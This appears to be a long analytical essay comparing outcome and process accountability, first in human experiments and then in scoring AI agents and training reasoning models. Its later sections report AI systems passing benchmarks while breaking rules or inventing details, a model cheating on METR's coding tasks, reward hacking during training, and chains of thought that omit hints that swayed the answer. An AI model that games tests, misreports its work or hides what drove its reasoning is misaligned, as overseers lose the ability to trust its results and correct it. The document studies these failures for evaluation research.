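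Chang and colleagues also report that people with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparison group who answered for outcomes. Accountability may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers recruited the people without it separately and gave them no feedback of any kind. Those people also had no training, but that probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes elsewhere in the tournament scored 0.269.

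Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only one version of each system, and that someone could always design a better form of process accountability. But their version was based on three years of evidence about what good forecasters do, which is more evidence than most employers have.

### Pooling nine experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis by Sharon and colleagues, examined whether outcome or process accountability works better. They found only seven usable studies, with nine experiments and 1,080 participants. They had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's article because it lacked the necessary figures. A broader review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) covered 266 experiments on accountability.

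Averaged over the nine experiments, outcome accountability had an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But the results varied widely between experiments. An estimated 96% of that variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average describes hardly any of them.

Sharon and colleagues then had two doctoral students in nursing rate the complexity of each task. Participants held accountable for outcomes performed better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with more complex tasks, while those held accountable for process performed better by 0.96 standard deviations in the three with simpler tasks.

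This resembles what de Langhe and colleagues found, but it is weaker support than it looks. Three experiments are very few, and I² was still 84% among the simple tasks and 92% among the complex ones. The complexity ratings are also debatable, since the raters gave inventing ideas for a new product the lowest possible score.

The pooled figures look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the overall average, −0.21 to 0.03, is about as narrow as it would be if all nine experiments were measuring the same effect, but an I² of 96% means that they weren't. The list of experiments also seems to contain misprints. It shows one experiment with 80 participants in the outcome group and none in the process group, and its sample sizes add up to 1,362, not 1,080. The idea that the task matters is plausible, but nobody should rely on these numbers until there are more experiments.

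### Box-ticking and gaming

Patil and colleagues point out that process accountability differs between the laboratory and the workplace. In most experiments, participants know that they will have to justify their methods, but not which methods their audience prefers. They try to prepare for any objection, which makes them think more broadly. An employee usually knows exactly what her boss wants because it is on a form, and she can satisfy him by following the form even when it doesn't suit the case.

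The two groups in the experiments may also have differed in how respected they felt, not only in what they were accountable for. Process participants often expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody finds it interesting, while outcome participants often got only a bonus for being right. Patil and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit came from feeling respected. If so, a manager who demands a written record of every step because she doesn't trust her staff shouldn't expect the same benefit.

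Box-ticking can take several forms. A school can file excellent lesson plans that nobody teaches from, and an intelligence agency can follow every rule for weighing evidence and still fail to foresee a war. Rules that once worked may stay in force after conditions change, because employees have an excuse for a bad result only if they followed the rules.

Having to justify a decision can also make people stick more closely to their own group's habits. *Do the Right Thing*, which reports an experiment simulating a meeting about an advertisement, argues that managers who have to justify themselves favour their own department's way of deciding. Those from a research department lean towards numbers, and those from a creative department lean towards empathy and personal judgment. This can make agreement harder without improving the decision.

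Outcome accountability also rewards people for luck, and people who fear punishment for bad luck may become too cautious or cut corners to get the right numbers. A teacher judged by test scores can alter students' answers, and a manager with a target for hiring minorities can reclassify jobs. Patil and colleagues cite evidence that people who must answer for accuracy are more likely to abandon a rule the experimenter has given them and look for something better. They see this as a sign of ingenuity, and sometimes it is, but abandoning the rule can lower accuracy when nothing better exists. If a rule for yes-or-no questions is right 70% of the time, someone who follows it on a random 70% of questions and does the opposite on the rest will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

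A promise to judge by process may also be hard to keep. The Dutch supervisors marked trainees down when their patients had bad luck. Employees who have seen this happen have reason to worry about results, whatever the official policy says.

Whether people prefer outcome or process accountability depends partly on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which American managers tended to want outcome accountability for people they suspected of taking advantage. Conservatives wanted it for state-school teachers, and liberals wanted it for corporate managers responsible for equal opportunities in hiring. After reading that teachers had responded to targets by tampering with test scores, liberals mostly blamed the targets and preferred to judge teachers by process, while conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter targets. When the cheats were corporate managers,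 each side took the other's position.

### When to use which

Process accountability makes most sense when people already know which methods work and when results are too rare or too noisy to judge by. Suppose a careful chemical plant operator has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one has a one in 1,000 chance. If both kinds are equally common, ten years without an accident raise the probability that an operator is careful only from 50% to about 50.2%. An employer would learn far more by watching whether the operator checks the valves. Process accountability is also useful when colleagues need to understand and build on each other's work, as the forecasters' notes suggest.

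Holding people accountable for outcomes makes more sense when conditions keep changing and nobody is sure which methods are best. The results also need to arrive often, be hard to fake, and be numerous enough for luck to average out. A forecasting tournament with 137 questions and clear answers is close to ideal, whereas a hospital that judged a surgeon by her last three operations would mostly be measuring chance.

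Many real jobs have some features of each, so employers often combine the two. Some banks, for example, limit the risks their investment staff may take and reward them for returns within those limits. Patil and colleagues warn that people given two goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other. The hybrid forecasters seem to have avoided this. Individually, they were about as accurate as the outcome forecasters, and their notes were nearly as persuasive as the process forecasters' notes. But Chang and colleagues tested only an equal split between accuracy and process, and the best balance is probably different for a surgeon, a teacher and a bank.

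## What is missed when AI systems are scored only on their outputs

A bank that judges its investment staff by both their methods and their returns could judge an AI agent the same way. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts as well as writes, for instance by looking up a booking and cancelling it. It usually leaves a *trace*, a record of its messages, tool calls and any written reasoning. Many developers nevertheless use *output-only scoring*. They grade the agent on its final answer, or on the state it leaves in a database, without looking at the trace.

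Outcome bias might seem to explain this habit and to be a reason to worry about it. The argument depends on four claims:

1. People give too much weight to results, even when they know how somebody reached a decision.
2. People who judge AI systems see the results first, and often see nothing else.
3. Two systems can produce the same output by methods that would behave differently in other cases.
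4. Those differences matter to the people who use the systems.

If all four claims are true, developers will trust some AI systems more than they should and will have trouble noticing it. The experiments on surgeons and gamblers support only the first claim, and their participants judged other people, not AI systems.

### Judging an algorithm by its luck

*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) tested whether outcome bias persists when an algorithm makes the decision. One participant, the principal, entrusted a risky investment to another, the agent, who could choose the investment personally or leave the choice to an algorithm. Some principals rewarded or penalised the agent before they knew how the investment had turned out, and others did so afterwards. The result strongly affected the rewards whether the agent or the algorithm had chosen.

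In *Human technology interaction*, a thesis containing an earlier version of the study, Ismagilova (2023) expected a larger bias when agents chose for themselves, but found no difference. She also expected agents to use the algorithm more when they knew that the principal would see the result first, because they could then blame the algorithm for a loss, but they didn't. In an earlier experiment she describes, with human agents, rewards given before the result fell between those for success and those for failure. So success seems to raise ratings and failure to lower them, which the studies of the bypass operation couldn't show.

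These principals were judging a person who might have used an algorithm. In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, students acting as investors instead chose directly between an algorithm and a human fund manager, the student in the session who had scored best on a test of finance and arithmetic. Both managers repeatedly chose between a bond that paid €3 and a share that paid €5 or €1. The share had a 70% chance of paying €5 in a good state and a 30% chance in a bad state. The computer drew a new state every six rounds. Investors saw every choice and payoff, and they could change managers after each set of six rounds.

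The researchers split each manager's results into skill and luck. Skill was the expected payoff of the manager's choices, given what the manager could have known at the time, and luck was the rest. Investors responded strongly to luck in the previous set but not reliably to skill, although past luck did not predict results in the next set. The algorithm earned €0.58 more per set on average, almost all of it from skill. But when one manager did better than the other in a set, luck was the main reason 65% of the time. This may be why investors moved to the algorithm so slowly. At equal fees, 56% chose it at the start and 63% at the end.

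Investors were no harsher on the algorithm's mistakes than on the human's. However, investors who saw a manager's choices didn't necessarily know how good those choices were. To judge skill, they had to work out the odds themselves, and skill varied less than luck, so its effect was harder to detect. Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel experiment is still better evidence that people overweight results when they fully understand the decision.

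*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes an experiment on blame with 149 participants. Each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or delegate the task. The choice was made for another person, who would earn a bonus if one randomly drawn answer was right. Some participants could delegate to another participant, and the others to a program that made as many errors as the people in the room. Participants also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person deciding for them, depending on that person's choice and the result. The table shows the average amounts added, in tokens worth 10 cents each.

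| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Could delegate to a person, but didn't** | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| **Delegated to a person** | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| **Could delegate to a machine, but didn't** | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| **Delegated to a machine** | 27.0 | 13.0 |

In every row, judges gave 13 to 15 more tokens for a right answer than for a wrong one. When somebody delegated to the machine, a wrong answer was no evidence of a bad decision, because everyone in that group had seen the same chart of the machine's errors. But a right answer also earned the judges money, so they may have been sharing their gains.

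*Hiding Behind Machines* concludes that people can shift blame on to machines. People who delegated to a machine that then failed received 4.4 tokens more than people who failed by themselves, while the difference with human delegates was only 1.0. The evidence is thin, because the machine result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), it was one of four similar tests, and none of the four directly compared machines with people. In another experiment, where a human and an AI shared responsibility for an error, people put more of it on the human, even when they were that human.

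People sometimes care how an algorithm came to be involved. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports that borrowers in a lending game were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, especially to an algorithm. The reason they gave was that the lender had made little effort. They were responding to process, but like the readers who preferred the poem that took 18 hours, they were judging effort rather than the quality of the method.

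So the first claim seems to extend to algorithms. But the participants were dividing small sums of money, and none of the experiments tested professional AI evaluators.

### A bias or a missing measurement?

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems, mainly score results. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) notes that well-known benchmarks for repairing software, using websites and serving customers mainly check whether the agent reached the right end state. However, some benchmarks of tool use check whether the agent called the right functions with the right inputs.

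The main objection to the argument is that scoring only outputs isn't outcome bias, which arises only when the judge already knows how the decision was made. A developer who runs a thousand tasks and counts the passes hasn't seen how the agent worked, so she has little besides the results to judge it by. Counting passes may also be more practical, since a program can check a database in seconds but reading a thousand traces could take her weeks.

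This objection defeats the simple version of the argument. The experiments on outcome bias don't show that a developer would ignore a trace if she read it. Researchers could test this by giving evaluators identical traces, marked as passes for some and as failures for others, and seeing whether the mark changed their opinion of the agent's steps. The study of Dutch supervisors ran a similar test with trainee doctors, but none of these studies ran one with AI systems. Outcome bias might also help explain why designers chose to score end states, but convenience explains that just as well.

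Omitting a measurement can still be a mistake if the developer could have made it with reasonable effort and it would have changed her answer. The effort is now often small. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then check its trace against them. Checking one trace took 139 seconds and cost about $0.019, so checking a thousand would cost about $19, plus a small charge for extracting the rules. Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave traces unread, at least in customer service.

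Developers still have to act on what the tool finds, and Sharma and colleagues warn that they will start to ignore its reports if it lists every slip of style alongside serious security breaches. Examining the traces is therefore worthwhile only if they contain something that would change a developer's mind.

### Corrupt success

Cao and colleagues looked for *corrupt success*, in which an agent passes a task despite breaking a required rule or misreporting something along the way. They used τ-bench, where an AI agent serves customers of an airline and an online shop, played by another language model. The agent gets a written policy on matters such as refunds. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each attempted every task four times.

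The researchers kept the benchmark's own pass mark and added six checks. Did the agent follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, and report data accurately? Did it respect the customer's wishes and answer her questions? The stricter score for each attempt is

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

where U is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and each I is 1 if the agent met that check and 0 if it didn't. A single violation therefore turns a pass into a fail.

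| | Shop: passed | Shop: passed with no violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| **Kimi-K2-Thinking** | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| **Mistral-Large-3** | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. The stricter score also changed the ranking. A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral by pass rate would have picked Mistral, which was much worse at following the rules. No model consistently passed without a violation. The best, GPT-5, did so on all four attempts for only 24% of the shop tasks, compared with 58% when violations were ignored.

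Some of these violations are faults in the output rather than the process. Mistral sometimes invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. A customer who gets the right flight but a made-up price has received a faulty product, because what the agent tells her is part of its output. The benchmark misses these errors because it checks too little of the output.

GPT-5 was also the judge for all six checks, including those on its own work. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes it reported in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but reviewing only the reported cases can't reveal violations the judge missed. If GPT-5 tends to overlook its own mistakes, its figure of 27% is too low and its lead over the other models is exaggerated.

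The benchmark itself had faults. Some tasks left out legitimate ways of solving the customer's problem, and two parts of the scoring could contradict each other. Sometimes the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't carry it out, and this occasionally produced an accidental pass. Cao and colleagues found only a few such cases. They also acknowledge that their score treats every violation as equally serious, so an unanswered question counts as much as an illegal refund.

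### Harmless and harmful shortcuts

The severity of the violations matters even more for the AgentPex result. Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on a later version of the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a perfect score on 58 of its 140 traces, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58.

Many of these violations did no harm. The agent's instructions prohibited writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Of the 723 violations in Claude's traces, 449 broke this one rule, and breaking it needn't affect the customer. Without these violations, the count of 48 might have been much lower.

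In one trace, a customer called Sophia suspects that she has booked several flights for the same day. The agent finds two duplicate bookings and cancels them. It gets full marks on the benchmark but 85 out of 100 from AgentPex. AgentPex flagged the agent for telling Sophia that her itinerary now made more sense, which broke an instruction against subjective comments, though few passengers would mind. It also flagged that the agent hadn't looked at the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. This matters more, because a cancellation can fail without an error message, and Sophia would then still have the flights.

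Other violations support the third claim, that the same output can come from methods that behave differently in other cases. The agent was supposed to use a calculator, but 11 times it did the arithmetic itself. Once, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. A test that checks only the total can't show whether the agent used the calculator, but the two methods may give different answers on a harder sum. Cao and colleagues found that Mistral made arithmetic errors when it calculated refunds.

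In the clearest case, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first checking the customer's identity, which happened seven times. A genuine customer would get the same change after a proper check, but without one, a thief could get it too. This also supports the fourth claim, since most customers would care whether the check was done. The problem was hard to see from the benchmark's scores. The pass rates were 38.6% for o4-mini, 41.4% for Claude and 37.5% for GPT-4.1, and o4-mini was the best of the three at following the required order of steps overall.

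A developer could also catch this fault without reading traces, by adding a few impostors to the simulated customers and checking whether their requests succeeded. The faults that output-only scoring misses therefore depend on which cases the test includes, and reading the trace is most useful for faults that nobody thought to test for.

Scoring only outputs can also miss errors when several AI agents work together. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents preparing software for release. The first says which verified version to use, the second names a different one, and the third writes a complete and valid set of instructions that leaves out the verified version. The instructions pass every check only because none of them tests which version the instructions name.

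Mazumder and colleagues built 900 tasks to measure this kind of failure in four fairly small models. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B was the best at passing on marked information, which travelled 94% of the way through the team on average. Yet when the researchers planted a false statement, it influenced 20.7% of that model's later responses. GPT 4.1 mini was worse at passing on information but slightly better at resisting the false statement (17.7%). A single score for finished work would hide such differences. The agents also lost more information when one had to combine messages from several others than when each passed its work to the next.

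Reading traces can't replace checking results, however. Sharma and colleagues tested how well AgentPex's scores for following the rules on responses identified tasks the agent had failed. A randomly chosen failed trace scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, when chance would give 50%. At the cut-off they chose, the tool flagged only 48% of the failures. Some errors leave the database wrong without showing up in the conversation, so a developer who read only the traces would miss them.

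All the models in these three studies were old by October 2026, so the studies' percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models may follow customer-service rules better, but they can also find more inventive ways to pass a test.

### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR is an exception to the practice of scoring only outputs. It also checks whether a model broke the rules of a task or exploited a loophole, and normally counts such cheating as a failure.

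Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimated the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it can complete half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

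The estimate depended enormously on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| **As failure** | 11.3 hours |
| **Not at all (attempts discarded)** | 71 hours |
| **As success** | over 270 hours |

Tasks lasting up to a day can produce an estimate of 270 hours because the estimate extends a trend. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1 as the tasks become 16 times longer. If the odds keep falling at that rate, they will reach 1 to 1 when the tasks are 16 times longer again, giving a horizon of 256 hours. Now suppose the model cheated on some of the 16-hour tasks and completed only 45% of them honestly. The same calculation gives a horizon of about 13 hours. Changing the marks for a few long tasks can therefore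 change the estimate twentyfold.

Scoring only the outputs would have given the highest figure, because the cheating attempts would have passed and the model would have received credit for work it didn't do. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly. But the resulting figure is more useful to someone who wants to know how long a task she can expect the model to do by the rules.

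Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It could also overstate the model's ability, if the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail. The 95% confidence interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval for the lowest figure, 5 to 40 hours, is narrower but still wide.

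METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Looking at how the model worked showed that the number from the outputs alone was unreliable, though it didn't produce a reliable number to replace it.

### When the output is enough

Sometimes the output contains everything needed to check it, so nobody needs the trace. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers. The answer is correct whether the system used a clever method or tried every number in turn.

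A *formal proof*, written in a language so precise that a computer program such as Lean can check every step, extends this to much harder mathematics. Lean would reject the method of the pupil who simplified 16/64 by striking out the sixes, because no valid rule allows that step. A formal proof is a product that includes its own justification. It doesn't show how the model found the proof, which may have involved many dead ends, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them.

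In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI had formalised only part of the work and warned that the rest could contain errors. Lean can check the formal proofs, but mathematicians have to check the reasoning in the others themselves. A high success rate among the formal proofs wouldn't show whether a particular informal proof is right, especially if the results that were easiest to formalise were also the easiest to prove.

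Even with a formal proof, somebody has to check that it proves the intended statement. Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the formal version says "two odd numbers" by mistake, the proof is trivial, since any such number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept this proof even though it doesn't solve the original problem.

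A valid proof also doesn't show that the model behaved well while producing it. If an AI agent broke into another team's computer and copied the proof, Lean would still accept it. The theorem would be true, but the other team would have good reason to want to see the trace.

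## Inspecting how an AI system reached its result

The trace would show the other team which computers the agent had connected to. It might not show why the agent broke in, and it would not include the computation that led it to do so. When people ask about an AI system's process, they may mean its recorded actions, its written reasoning or its internal computation. Good evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about another.

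### Actions, written reasoning and computation

An agent's *recorded actions* are the searches it ran, the files it opened and the changes it made. The software around the model usually keeps this record, so the model can't easily leave anything out. For Sophia's duplicate flights, the record would show which bookings the agent looked up and which it cancelled. It wouldn't show why the agent chose those two, or any information that didn't pass through a recorded tool, such as a fact already in the agent's instructions.

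The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It can contain things that the model's actions don't reveal, such as a plan it dropped or a guess about how someone will score its work. But it may leave out whatever decided the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

The *internal computation* is the arithmetic inside the neural network that produces every word of both the reasoning and the answer. It is the real cause of the result, but it consists of an enormous quantity of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers can look for particular information in it. For instance, they can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from those numbers while the model is still writing its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research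 with probes in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, warned that written steps don't necessarily represent a model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. A chain of thought can therefore contain mistakes that didn't affect the answer, or be flawless even though the model got its answer by a shortcut.

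### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Developers can use a model's steps to train it as well as to check it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. *Outcome supervision* bases the reward on the final answer, while *process supervision* bases it on each step.

One of the problems in Uesato and colleagues' experiments concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? One model's solution amounts to this:

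1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer is right, so outcome supervision gives the solution full marks. Someone marking the steps would accept the first and reject the second, because a day doesn't contain two days. If the reward is the share of correct steps, the solution earns only a half. (The multiplication in the second step is what the problem needs, so the model may have computed the right thing and described it badly.)

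*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and process rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to produce when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards can identify that step, but they take more work to collect and are easier for a model to exploit if they are badly specified.

### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on school-level arithmetic problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

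In some versions, a second model, the scorer, chose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. The other versions used the most common answer.

| What the model and scorer learned from | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: final answers. No scorer** | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| **Model: worked solutions. No scorer** | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| **Model: final answers. Scorer: final answers** | 16.6% | 12.4% |
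| **Model: worked solutions. Scorer: final answers** | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| **Model: worked solutions. Scorer: labelled steps** | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Without a scorer, the two kinds of training gave almost the same final-answer error. But out of 100 problems, the model trained on final answers would reach about 15 correct answers with a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with about 9 for the model trained on worked solutions. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% estimate would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

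The scorer that had learned only from final answers did nearly as well as the one that had learned from labelled steps. Its judgments matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the scorer found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant might get better ratings by manipulating its users.

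*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder, competition-style problems. Researchers at OpenAI trained one scorer on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and another on final answers. For each problem, each scorer then picked the attempt it rated highest out of many. The step-trained scorer's picks had wrong final answers on 21.8% of problems in the main test. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, its error rate was 27.1%, compared with 36.2% for the scorer trained on final answers.

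Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a right answer counted as correct. The two scorers had also learned from different solutions, but the step-trained one still did better in a smaller experiment where both learned from the same ones. The researchers did not use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that checking steps is a good way to choose between solutions, but not that rewarding steps produces a better reasoner.

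### What rewarding steps has achieved since

Many developers nevertheless kept rewarding final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used simple rules for accuracy and format to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers tried rewarding individual steps early in the project but dropped the approach. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected the model being trained to exploit any scorer that was itself a model.

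Exploiting a reward in this way is called *reward hacking*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a case in which a reward for helpfulness kept rising during training while the model got worse at programming contests. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled people's. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

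Rewarding only answers also has some theoretical support. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap between the two seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But the polynomial factor could be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a solution with 100 steps could require 10,000 times as much data.

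Researchers disagree about whether rewarding models for correct final answers also produces good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, this kind of training improved the models from early on, and the improvement carried over to new questions.

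Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked instead whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut a model's chain of thought short at each point and made it answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of its final answer after the first k pieces of text, and p_T the probability after all T of them, their measure is

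CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

After a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on final answers, its score fell on 19 of 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning wasn't needed.

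These two sets of results are compatible, since a model can write a correct derivation of an answer it already has. Unneeded reasoning isn't necessarily deceptive. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still show the working if a teacher asks for it. But someone who inspects that working to find out how she got the answer will be misled. Yu and colleagues could fix the problem without losing accuracy by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer.

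*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards train models to guess an answer and then check it, because this gets more reward than giving up and the same reward as deriving the answer. Nobody has yet tested this with a controlled training experiment.

Step rewards have had some recent successes. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), an agent trained with step rewards scored 78.7% on a test of data analysis and outperformed one trained only on outcomes. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school arithmetic. It answered 63.7% of the problems correctly after training with step rewards and 53.8% after training with outcome rewards.

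Palandye and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that step rewards also improved the reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model's solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. With a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward, 60% of solutions were well formed and 61.1% of all answers were correct. These results come from one small model, but they show why final-answer error and reasoning error need to be measured separately.

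In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied process supervision to whole proofs. A verifier model scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. These scores determined a second model's reward. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the mathematicians who checked its work. Process supervision is easier to apply to proofs than to private reasoning, because the steps of a proof are part of what the reader asked for.

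### Whether models mention the hints they use

To test faithfulness, researchers can plant an influence and see whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. (*Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes 25% as the low for some types of hint, not as an overall rate.)

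Young ran a similar test on 12 publicly available models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate system, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, then each judged whether the reasoning had openly relied on the hint.

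Claude judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The table shows the results for the five hints that added text to the question. The sixth changed the order of the options.

| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the other system |
|---|---|---|
| **It had chosen this answer before** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
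| **A Stanford professor favoured this answer** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **The question's data listed this answer as correct** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expected this answer** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **Somebody had taken this answer from the key without permission** | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Larger models weren't reliably more faithful. R1's faithfulness score was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found for it. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's study, and the judges may have used different standards, so the two results can't show that R1 had become more faithful.

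As in the detergent study, some of the target answers may have had another cause. A model almost evenly split between two options could switch to the hinted one because the prompt was longer, and then not mentioning the hint would be accurate. Young reduced this risk by setting the models to answer as predictably as possible.

Models often mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer they gave the user. A rough keyword count found hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. But the models were told to select one option, so many answers may have omitted the hint simply because they were brief. In either case, a user who sees only such an answer would miss the hint's influence.

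### How far the comparison with people goes

The models' omissions resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who never mentioned position. But the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a model writes its chain of thought before answering and uses that text as it produces the answer. This is closer to thinking aloud. The reasoning can affect the answer, although Yu and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

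People and models may also leave things out for different reasons. The shoppers apparently didn't know that position had affected them. GPT-OSS-120B had usually written about the hint moments before leaving it out, so it had the information. What a model mentions also depends on what its training rewarded, so similar rates of omission in people and models wouldn't show that the omissions had the same cause.

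Models are easier to test than people because an experimenter can give the same model the same question with and without a hint, whereas a woman in Nisbett and Bellows's study could not read a second version of the applicant's file without remembering the first. But the hint experiments lack the comparison with outside observers that Nisbett and Wilson thought essential. Anyone who read a prompt containing a professor's opinion could guess that the opinion affected the answer. A model that mentions the opinion may be making the same guess from the prompt, without any access to its own computation.

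Like the stockings study, these tests use situations chosen to mislead, so they can't show how often reasoning is faithful when nobody has planted a hint.

### When reasoning is written to please a grader

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. A chain of thought has good *monitorability* if a reader can tell from it when the system is misbehaving. It doesn't have to describe the whole computation, as long as it usually contains some sign of the misbehaviour. Rewarding the system for reasoning that looks good can remove those signs.

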